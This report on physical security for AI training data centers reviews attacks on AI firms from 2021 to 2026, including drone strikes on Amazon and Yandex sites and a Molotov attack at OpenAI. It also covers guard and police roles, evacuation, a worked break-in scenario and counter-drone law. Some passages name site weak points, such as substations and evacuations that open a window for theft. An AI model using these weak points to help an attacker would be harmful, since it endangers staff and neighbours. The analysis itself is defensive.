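Vetting and shielded rooms protect a site mainly from spies. The people publicly known to have attacked or threatened AI companies and data centers since 2021 were mostly individuals with strong opinions and little skill. They can still kill someone, start a fire or cut off the power. Guards, receptionists and technicians are the first people who have to deal with them.

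### Attacks and threats since 2021

The FBI learned of Seth Pendley, a Texan, after someone reported his alarming posts on a militia forum, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*. In early 2021, Pendley told an FBI source that he wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and "kill off about 70% of the internet". He sent a list of possible targets, drew a map of the one he chose, and in April collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee. The devices were inert, and agents arrested him as soon as he had loaded them into his car, so Amazon's guards never had to stop him. He pleaded guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*.

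On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. Callers had told police that a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that a message to staff said he had been at OpenAI's premises before. A previous visitor may know where the entrances are and how reception handles visitors.

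In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had spoken in favor of data center construction, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). The councillor was unharmed. Days later, on April 10, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at 3:37 a.m. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit, says he reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5:00, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man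 accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The two April 10 incidents were 83 minutes apart, long enough for someone at the home to alert the headquarters and every training site by phone. The suspect's papers also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be executives and investors at other AI companies, so those companies needed a warning too.

The power supply is a weak point for training sites. Prosecutors say that on June 21, 2026, a man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, that powers a nearby data center and tried to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker. The explosion burned him severely and caused $148,000 in damage, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. He called 911 himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). His trial is due to start in March 2027.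 The substation belongs to the utility SRP, so a data center's guards would not normally patrol it.

### Lawful protest

Opposition to data centers is common, and nearly all of it is legal. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, both critical of AI companies, condemned the April attack. The suspect had used a PauseAI chat forum two years earlier, as had many people who did not attack anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Fortune against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

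Police and companies can monitor too broadly when they look for threats. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centers. This intrudes on people's rights, and staff who must read thousands of harmless posts are more likely to miss a real threat, as happens with an oversensitive fence sensor. It may also discourage tips, because somebody who feels watched for holding an unpopular opinion has less reason to call the FBI about a dangerous acquaintance.

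Some local disputes over data centers have involved threats. In April 2026, deputies in California's Imperial Valley arrested a man over alleged threats of violence against a data center developer, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats to local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

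A site can tell its guards to record conduct and ignore opinions. They should log a threat, a cut fence, an attempt to enter or a blocked emergency gate, but not a person on a public road who is holding a sign or filming the building.

### Who responds

Guards usually reach an intruder first. Many work for a contractor, and in the United States they normally have no police powers. They can refuse entry, tell someone to leave and call the police. Many states also let private citizens detain a person they catch committing a serious crime, but the rules differ, and a guard who detains someone unlawfully may be sued. This is one reason employers often tell guards only to observe and report.

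An armed guard can stop an attack before the police arrive. On November 4, 2026, a gunman drove through the fence of a Citibank office campus near Tampa and shot and killed an employee. CNN's *Security guard stops gunman who drove into Tampa-area Citibank Center* reports that the first emergency calls came at 12:11 p.m. and that deputies responded within a minute. According to Boston 25 News' *Tampa Citibank shooting* (2026), an armed guard confronted the gunman at 12:15 and shot him. Police video from 12:16 shows an officer still running across the campus. Police would take longer to reach a training site on the edge of a small town, so the site would depend on its guards for much longer.

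Armed guards need licenses and regular practice, and they may shoot the wrong person, such as a technician who comes through an unexpected door at night. RAND's scale calls for armed guards only at SL5.

The control room directs the guards, checks alarms on camera, locks doors and calls the police. The local force then sends whoever is on duty. In July 2026, deputies in Loudoun County, Virginia, interrupted five thieves who had loaded more than $100,000 worth of copper wire into a truck at a data center construction site. They caught three after a chase, according to FOX 5 DC's *3 arrested, 2 wanted for $100k copper heist*. Loudoun has many data centers, so its deputies probably know such sites better than most. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* notes that elsewhere, the force that responds first may have only a few officers available.

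Federal agencies arrive later. The FBI investigates bombings, terrorism and foreign spying, while CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, mainly advises. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers. The proposal would give operators a clear federal contact but would not add officers on site.

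### What to agree before an emergency

Police1 argues that a company's security plan is no substitute for a plan for the public emergency services. Officers need to know the site before they are called to it. A useful site plan shows gates, stairs, exits and camera coverage, along with dangers officers may not expect, such as high-voltage equipment, large batteries and fire-suppression gas. The plan would also help an attacker, so the operator could keep it in a locked box at the gate and give the police dispatcher a less detailed copy.

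The operator also has to decide how police get through the doors. Officers chasing a gunman won't wait at a vestibule or sign a visitor log. The SL5 draft requires an escort in a red zone for anyone without top-tier clearance, but 367 deputies came to the Citibank campus, and no site could escort that many. A sensible rule would be to admit police at once, give them emergency badges that open every door, and treat every room they enter as unchecked until technicians have inspected it.

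One person must be in command at all times. A guard supervisor can lead until the police arrive, then hand over to the senior officer and stay nearby to answer questions. When the danger has passed, the officer formally hands the building back. Without an agreed handover, technicians may restart machines in a hall that officers are still searching.

The tenant needs a direct line to the control room, and it needs a duty officer with authority to stop a training run. Without the direct line, an alarm at a campus like Abilene could pass from one company to the next and reach the tenant only after the theft is over.

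### Training by role

Each role needs to practice a few actions for each kind of emergency. A training plan could divide them as follows:

| Event | Guards and reception | Control room | Technicians and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced entry | Go to agreed positions and keep the intruder in view | Check the alarm, lock inner doors, call police | Move away and report what they saw |
| Impostor | Keep the visitor outside and call a number already on file | Look for a matching work order | Never open a door for someone whose badge fails |
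| Bomb threat | Keep the note or write down the exact words | Call police and the manager who decides on evacuation | Report unfamiliar objects without touching them |
| Armed attacker | Confront the attacker if armed and authorized, otherwise take cover | Warn everyone and tell police where the attacker is | Leave if there is a safe route, otherwise hide behind a locked door |
| Drone sighting | Note the time, place and direction | Save the video, notify police, check for other alarms | Report it and come in from the roof or yard |
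| Evacuation | Watch the unlocked doors from outside | Watch the empty halls on camera | Leave by the nearest exit without collecting equipment |
| Suspected insider | Tell only the named investigator | Preserve video and door records | Report privately and don't confront anyone |

Contractors are the hardest group to train because the people on site change constantly. A short briefing on their first day could cover how to report a concern, where to go and which doors they must not hold open. Guards and control room staff need repeated practice, especially at night, when fewer people are there to help.

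Bomb threats can arrive through social media, so the staff who answer a company's accounts need the same training as the person who answers the phone. In April 2026, someone sent a private message to Georgia Power's public Instagram account claiming that an employee had planted a detonation device in the utility's headquarters. The company evacuated or locked down two buildings in different cities while bomb squads searched them and found nothing, according to WNYMedia's *Holland man charged after Instagram bomb threat to Georgia Power* (2026).

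A case at OpenAI shows how to handle a suspected insider. On September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded an engineer near the room almost a dozen times in September, The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device, fired the engineer and referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on October 9. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who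 allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI says it has no sign that he took model weights.

If a technician finds a strange device behind a rack, it is better to leave it alone and call the investigator from another room. Pulling it out and throwing it away destroys evidence, and asking colleagues whose it is may warn the person who put it there.

SP 800-53, the NIST catalog, requires preparation of this kind but lets the organization decide most of the content and how often to repeat the training. AT-2 covers general security training, including the warning signs of an insider threat, and AT-3 covers training for particular roles. IR-2 covers training for incidents, IR-3 testing the response, IR-4 handling an incident and IR-8 the written plan. Only the high-impact baseline includes practice with simulated incidents, and training in operating physical security equipment is optional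 at every level. AT-2 is written for users of the computer system, so it could exclude a guard or cleaner without an account. An operator could meet much of this with an annual slide show, which would do little to prepare a receptionist to turn away an intruder dressed as a police officer.

### Why an evacuation needs its own plan

A fire alarm that releases the doors gives an insider one of the best opportunities to carry out a drive. People leave quickly with bags that nobody has searched, technicians working under the two-person rule may lose sight of each other, and the halls are then empty.

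On November 18, 2026, managers evacuated part of a QTS data center campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, after a shooting threat. Police arrived around 12:51 p.m., searched the site, declared it safe and handed control back to the managers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*. That report describes a written note, while WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) says the threat was called in. If the threat was a note left on campus, its author may have a badge.

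Several measures can reduce the security risk of an evacuation without slowing it down. Exit doors can open freely from the inside and stay locked from the outside. Guards can stand outside them, and cameras with backup power can keep recording the halls. If the assembly point is inside the outer fence but well away from the buildings, guards can search people before they leave the site. Four guards spending 15 seconds on each person could search 400 people in 25 minutes. Everyone who returns should go through the normal entry checks, and staff should compare the equipment in the halls with the inventory before work resumes.

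This plan would be dangerous in a shooting, because a crowd at a known assembly point is an easy target and a locked outer gate can trap it. Boston 25 News reports that one employee at the Citibank campus described hundreds of people running for a gate that was secured. Pedestrian gates in the outer fence should therefore also open from the inside, and in an armed attack guards should let people leave unsearched, since protecting lives matters more than the possible loss of a drive.

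### A break-in from alarm to restart

The following example takes place at an imaginary leased campus the size of Abilene, with one tenant training one model across every hall.

At 2:10 a.m., a sensor on the outer door of a data hall raises an alarm. The operator in the control room replays the video and sees two people with tools. By 2:11, the operator has warned the three technicians on shift and locked the inner doors against entry, while leaving the exits usable. The operator then calls the police and the tenant's duty officer. One guard goes to the hall and another goes to the gate to meet the police. At 2:15, the intruders get through the inner door, and a rack alarm sounds.

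The duty officer now has to decide what to do about the training run and the encryption keys. Withholding further keys is the easiest step, since it protects stored copies and can be reversed, but it doesn't remove weights already decrypted in the machines' memory. Cutting the hall's outside connections stops a transfer over the network but not the removal of a drive. Turning off the machines clears their memory, but it also erases traces of any malicious program there and loses all progress since the last save. If the system saves every 30 minutes, the average loss is 15 minutes of work. Saving first would avoid this loss but write another full copy of the model to storage during a break-in.

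The officer stops releasing keys, disconnects the hall and shuts down the racks whose alarms have sounded. By the earlier estimate for idle chips, stopping the whole campus costs nearly half a million dollars an hour, and stopping one of its 32 halls costs about $15,000 an hour. An officer with a $10,000 spending limit would have to wake a manager for approval before stopping even one hall for an hour, so the limit should reflect these costs.

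Police arrive at 2:31 and take command. They catch one intruder in the hall but can't find the second. Officers search the building room by room until 5:00, then find the second intruder hiding in the yard. Police return control of the building to the supervisor in writing. The hall stays closed while investigators photograph it and collect evidence, and the operator copies the video and door records before the system overwrites them.

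Technicians then have to find out whether anyone altered the machines. If a pair of technicians needs an hour per rack, ten pairs would take about 18 hours to check the hall's roughly 175 racks. The lost time would cost around $270,000 if the other halls could keep training, and more than $8 million if the whole run had to stop. If cameras and door sensors show that the intruders touched only six racks, one pair can finish in six hours. Each pair compares serial numbers with the inventory, looks for extra devices and swapped cables, and checks the machines' built-in software against a trusted copy. Some alterations to a chip would be invisible, so the tenant may prefer to remove suspect parts permanently.

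Before the restart, the tenant issues new keys, checks that nobody has changed a copy of the model saved before 2:10, and restores that copy. The tenant and the operator both sign off on the hall. Staff then watch the restarted machines closely for unexpected connections or errors.

This tenant knew about the break-in within minutes. At a shared site, the operator would also have to tell other customers, within the deadlines in their contracts, which rooms the intruders entered, when, and whether they reached those customers' equipment. Police may ask the operator to withhold some details, so the first notice might have to be short.

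### Testing whether the plan works

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an invented incident. Police1 suggests combining a credible threat with an unexplained outage at the same facility, which forces police, firefighters and the operator to agree on who decides what. A tabletop exercise can reveal that two people both think they are in command, but not whether a door opens or a radio works inside a hall full of metal.

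Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, wants sites to run drills that "test whether dispatch can reach the right person at 2 a.m." and to practice emergency access. He also wants a named person to correct each gap by a deadline.

In a penetration test, testers try to get past reception or through a door, and most staff aren't told about the test. The testers need written permission and a contact who can immediately call off the guards and police. At a site with armed guards, a surprise test could get a tester killed, so it should avoid anything that looks like an armed attack.

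The US Department of Energy tests armed guards at its nuclear sites with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock enemy attacks and the guards fight back. Under its *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players*, players use weapons that fire blanks and lasers, and detectors that register hits. Guards start from their normal positions. Referees called controllers follow both sides but may not coach them, and "dead" players must stay silent and may not point out the enemy. Controllers can also simulate jammed radios. Anyone who sees a serious danger can freeze the exercise. Players discuss disagreements in a review afterwards.

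The safety rules make the results less realistic. Players may not fight hand to hand, must obey the site's speed limits and can't shoot at anyone within 10 feet (3 meters). A guard force that arrives late in an exercise might have driven faster in a real attack, but so might the attackers. Most data centers have no armed force to test in this way, but their own exercises could still use neutral referees, normal starting positions and a review.

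It is hard to prove that training improves results. The Citibank guard stopped a gunman, but an untrained guard might have done the same. Drill scores are better evidence, unless staff know the test in advance, as they did at Y-12. If guards at a single site caught 60% of impostors before a course and 80% after it, the site would need roughly 80 tests before and 80 after to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. That would take more than 13 years at one test a month. A provider with 40 similar sites could finish in four months by running the same monthly test at each and pooling the results.

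## Attacks from beyond the fence and the drone strikes of 2026

Guards, vestibules and exit searches work against people who come onto a site in small numbers, but they do little against rifle fire from outside the fence, an attacking army or drones. In 2026, air attacks put data centers out of service in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Russia and Ukraine.

### Metcalf and Myanmar

In the early hours of April 16, 2013, gunmen fired more than 100 shots at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, from outside its fence. Someone had already cut telephone cables nearby. The bullets damaged 17 transformers, and repairs took almost a month and cost about $15 million. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Police have never publicly identified the attackers.

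Chain link doesn't stop bullets. A solid wall around the transformers would have helped, as would cameras covering the ground beyond the boundary.

After Metcalf, federal regulators ordered the organization that writes the grid's reliability rules to produce a physical security standard. The mandatory standard, CIP-014, took effect in 2015. It requires owners of major transmission substations to identify any that could destabilize the grid or cause cascading outages if an attacker disabled them. For each one, owners must assess the threats and carry out a security plan. Outside reviewers check the list of substations and the plans, but the standard doesn't prescribe walls, guards or response times.

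CIP-014 is meant to protect the grid rather than individual customers. A substation that feeds a single campus can usually fail without causing wider outages, so the standard probably doesn't cover most substations at training sites. A developer that wants the same assessment for its own power supply has to ask the utility or landlord for it.

During the coup of February 1, 2021, Myanmar's soldiers entered data centers in several cities, ordered technicians at gunpoint to shut down the internet, and cut cables themselves. Private guards can't be expected to fight their own country's army, and staff may have to open every door. Protection then has to come from measures that nobody on site can undo, such as keeping the encryption keys in another country. Beyond that, a developer's main defense against a host government is choosing which country to build in.

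### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Another drone struck near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was then unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed responsibility and said the sites supported US military and intelligence networks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain*.

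Besides the damage from the explosions, Amazon said the strikes cut power to its equipment and that water used to put out fires damaged more of it, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

Amazon's two Gulf regions each have three availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and cooling. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and disrupted more than 109 cloud services, along with several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem. Bahrain lost one zone that day and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that civil defense crews fought a fire at a company's building after an Iranian attack. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according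 to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but the claim remains unconfirmed.

On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no completion date. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

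Separate zones, like rings of security, protect best when they fail independently. In a small country, an attacker who picks targets removes that independence, because the same drones can reach every zone. Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in four days. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers for about a month, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's response as "mirror-like".

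The first strike, on October 8, started a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut the site down. The second disabled several modules at Kaluga on October 9. The third, on October 11, stopped all work at Vladimir, and Yandex advised cloud customers to use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Drones also hit a Sberbank site on October 14 and a site of the internet company VK on October 18, though VK said its services kept running.

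Two of these sites held the machines Yandex trains its AI models on. Sasovo had the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir had Galushkin, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). The three supercomputers have a combined peak performance of about 70 petaflops, which implies roughly 3,600 Nvidia A100 chips, less than 1% of the number Abilene can hold.

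Accounts of what happened to the supercomputers conflict. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), citing an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, says the cooling systems drew in outside air and carried soot into the racks, causing widespread short circuits. On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has a commercial reason to play down the damage, but even by its own account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the strikes. An attacker can therefore stop training without destroying a chip. Moving the machines is not an option for a much larger site such as Abilene, which would have about 5,600 racks at full size.

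Yandex restored the main functions of all its services by the end of October. Russia's digital ministry helped it find backup sites, according to *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that engineers also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who expected deliveries of replacement equipment to take up to six months.

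Yandex could not restore 2.84% of its cloud customers' data. It blamed critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. Yandex now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines.

### The change of plan for Stargate UAE

The attacks in the Gulf affected plans for one of the largest frontier training sites, although neither Amazon nor Yandex lost such a site. The UAE had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of its supposed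 location.

In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across several locations. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The new design also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and possibly blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. Work on the first phase was due to continue with some added protection against air attack.

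G42 said the project was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that nobody had yet signed a lease for OpenAI's share, 20% of the full campus. Both could be true, because a developer can build a hall before its tenant commits.

Dispersal makes some other security work harder. If the UAE split a square campus into five equal square ones with the same total area, it would have √5, or about 2.2, times as much fence to monitor. Each site would also need its own guards, alarm checks and vetted technicians. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current power demand, so each of the five sites could need up to about 5%. More sites would also mean more substations,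 cable routes and undersea links, which Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, says must be protected, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

### How a site detects drones

Drone detection, like perimeter detection, combines sensors that have different weaknesses.

| Method | What it picks up | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes from objects in the air | Small drones resemble birds; buildings block the view |
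| Radio | Signals between a drone and its pilot | Misses drones that aren't transmitting |
| Acoustic | Motor and propeller noise | Short range; other noise can drown it out |
| Optical | Visible or thermal images | Needs a clear view; fog and rain reduce range |

Acoustic sensors probably suit training sites least, because chillers and gas turbines are loud. In IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026), Tom Patterson, who leads emerging technology security at the consultancy Accenture, recommends radio scanning. Finding drones that send no radio signals also requires radar, and cameras can then show control room staff what the radar has found.

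Staff have little time to act on a drone alarm. A small drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 2 kilometers in 100 seconds, and a long-range attack drone flying at 50 meters per second covers the same distance in 40 seconds. The control room could use that time to call people in from the yard, but guards who need 300 seconds to respond would arrive too late. A site can stop a drone only if counter-drone equipment and a person with authority to use it are already there.

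Harmless drones are also common. US agencies counted more than 600 incursions into restricted airspace around World Cup venues in 11 cities by June 20, nine days after the tournament began, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Most of those pilots were probably careless or curious. A site that treated every drone as an attack would have the same nuisance alarm problem as a site with oversensitive fence sensors.

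### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Defeating a drone means jamming its signals, taking control of it, catching it or destroying it. Jamming can disrupt other people's communications, and a drone shot down over a training site may land on a transformer. US law therefore restricts defeating drones much more than detecting them.

| Who | Detection | Defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Private site operator | Often lawful, depending on how the system works | Generally illegal |
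| State or local officers with online certification | Allowed | Not allowed, even in an emergency |
| State or local officers with FBI hands-on training | Allowed | Allowed against credible threats |
| Justice and Homeland Security departments | Allowed | Allowed within limits set by Congress |

Operators need legal advice even if they only want to detect drones. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 *Advisory on the Application of Federal Laws* explains that a system's legality depends on what it does, not on whether its maker calls it passive or active. Radar, cameras and microphones raise fewer problems under surveillance law than equipment that captures the contents of a drone's radio signals. AVweb's *Agencies Issue Advisory On Drone Detection Tech* notes that interfering with a drone may also break laws against damaging computers or aircraft.

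In 2018, Congress first gave the justice and homeland security departments powers to defeat drones, which the defense and energy departments also have. The SAFER SKIES Act extended these powers to state, local and tribal police in December 2025, under conditions set by a federal rule that took effect on July 1, 2026. Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the rule's two levels of certification. Officers must also use approved types of equipment, and any system that transmits radio signals needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The new state and local powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the FCC (2026).

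Few police forces can use these powers yet. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) say that only 46 agencies had staff with the hands-on training by July. The country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies. The training takes place only at an FBI center in Alabama, and the chamber wants the government to open more locations. Until then, an operator should ask its local police whether anyone there has the training, but assume that no one does.

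In May 2026, more than nine years after Congress's first deadline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a separate proposal that would let sites request bans on drone flights overhead. A standard restriction would normally reach 400 feet (120 meters) above the ground and end at the property line, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Information technology is among the 16 eligible sectors. An applicant would have to show that an attack could have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the country, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). It is unclear whether a site that only trains models would qualify, since few people outside the company would immediately notice if it stopped.

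Such a ban could make detection more useful. Pilots who obey the rules would stay away, and most who are allowed in would have to notify the site first, so an unexpected drone would be more suspicious. The ban would not physically stop a drone or let the data center's operator interfere with one. Police could find a careless pilot through Remote ID, a broadcast signal that gives the locations of the drone and its control station, but a determined attacker is unlikely to transmit it.

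### What passive measures protect

Operators can't lawfully shoot down drones, so most of what they can do is limit the damage. Each measure protects something different.

| Measure | Service to users | Training run | Secrecy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and solid walls around outdoor equipment | Helps against gunfire and vehicle bombs | Same | Little effect |
| Hardened or buried halls and equipment | Helps if power and cooling also survive | Same | Makes forced entry harder |
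| Spare transformers | Shortens an outage | Shortens a pause | No effect |
| Separated halls | Saves part of the capacity | Allows a restart on fewer chips | Little effect |
| Checkpoint copies elsewhere | Helps if other chips can run the model | Saves the progress made so far | Adds a copy to guard |

The force of an explosion falls quickly with distance, so a wide yard between the road and the buildings protects against a vehicle bomb, but not against a drone, which can fly over the yard. Drones can also fly over walls unless there is a roof, and any enclosure around equipment that gives off heat must let air in and out.

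An underground hall still has to get rid of its heat, so some cooling equipment usually stays on the surface along with the power lines. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defenses are costly and may not reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. An attacker could instead hit the supporting power infrastructure. Burying a hall is therefore most useful when the operator also has protected backup power and cooling.

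Some cheaper design choices limit the damage from a hit. If T-invariant is right about the soot, closed water loops like those at Abilene would be safer than cooling that blows outside air through the racks. Amazon's water damage is a reason to divide fire suppression into small zones, so that putting out a fire at one end of a building doesn't soak the machines at the other.

**Spare transformers.** A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. By the earlier estimate, idle chips at Abilene would waste about $11 million a day, so a $10 million spare would pay for itself if it shortened an outage by a day. The spare has to fit the site's voltage and connections, and should be stored far enough from the working transformer that one attack can't destroy both. Moving and installing it takes a crew and a heavy truck, which the operator can arrange in advance.

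Separating halls can limit the damage from a strike. At Kaluga, drones disabled several modules, but only part of the site went offline. Distance and firewalls between halls can keep a fire from spreading, and separate power lines keep a fault in one hall from stopping another. A training run that uses every hall will still stop when one fails. At Abilene, which has 32 halls, the run would continue about 3% more slowly if the software could restart it on the remaining 31. Separation helps much less if all the halls share one cooling plant or substation.

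If the whole campus burns, the checkpoints stored there are lost too, so the operator needs copies at a distant site. In the earlier break-in example, saving every 30 minutes kept the average loss to 15 minutes of training. If the operator sent a copy to the distant site only once a day, losing the campus would mean losing an average of 12 hours of training. The remote copy must include everything needed to resume training, not only the weights, and someone has to test that it works.

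Sending copies to another site conflicts most directly with preventing theft, because that site needs the same protection as the original. Sending them less often gives a thief fewer chances to intercept one but puts more training progress at risk. Losing a week of progress on a model that took months to train may be tolerable, unlike losing the only copy.

A strike can also expose the weights at the damaged site to theft. Firefighters, salvage crews and engineers enter in a hurry, fences may be down, and badge readers and cameras may have no power. The operator should post guards around the damaged building, account for every drive, including broken ones, and have two people accompany any equipment that leaves.

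### Who should defend data centers, and who should pay

Most companies can't protect a site from a foreign military. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* argues that no cloud provider in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't happen again. Governments and companies therefore have to settle how much each should do to protect these sites.

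Britain made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. This gave operators a dedicated government team, better access to security agencies and more support in an emergency, but no air defenses or money for walls. In the US, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August 2026 that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, covering model weights and chips as well as data centers. Johnson reports that companies in designated sectors can get threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to get this protection eventually, perhaps through the existing information technology sector. Hayden also predicts that agencies would fight over which of them leads.

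In September, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Virginia district has many data centers, introduced a narrower proposal, a bill that would require a federal strategy to protect communities near data centers from hostile attacks, MeriTalk reports. A strategy would at least require someone to decide which sites need protection. Protecting the neighbors also matters, because a drone aimed at a substation may miss and hit a house.

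The argument over who should pay is sharpest for air defense. There is a case for using taxes, because only the state may lawfully shoot down most drones and the public suffers when banks and hospitals lose their cloud services. But there is also a case for charging the owners of a $31 billion campus, who chose its location and keep its profits. Interceptors are also scarce, and using one to guard a training run makes it unavailable to protect a power station or a city. Companies could reasonably pay for detection, walls, spares and backups, while the state decides which sites warrant active defense. Russia has gone further in making protection a duty. In August, President Vladimir Putin gave the state power to take control of critical infrastructure that owners had protected poorly against drones.

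Developers can avoid some of these costs through their choice of country. Brookings points out that services that answer users quickly benefit from being near them, but training depends much less on location. A company could therefore serve customers in the Gulf from local data centers and train its models elsewhere. Brookings also warns that placing many training clusters abroad could draw the US into defending them. A host country's promise to protect a site doesn't guarantee its safety. Developers still have reasons to build in the Gulf, including cheap power, fast permits and investment from Gulf funds.

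Insurance spreads the financial loss without preventing it. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover, which has become more expensive in the Gulf since March. If an insurer put the annual chance of total loss at a site like Abilene at 1%, the expected loss would be $312 million a year, before the insurer's margin. A payout could eventually replace the building but would not recover stolen weights, and the owner may not be able to buy new chips quickly, especially if it faces export controls, as Yandex does.

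### What the strikes mean for sites in the United States

There is a good case that the strikes are weak evidence of the risk to American sites. Iran and Ukraine attacked targets within range of their own forces, during wars in which both sides were already hitting infrastructure. An attack on Texas by a hostile country would have to cross an ocean or start inside the US, and would invite a military response. Known attackers in the US have so far mostly been individuals with crude weapons. Heavy spending on missile defense would therefore protect a site against a less likely attack than one through an unguarded loading dock.

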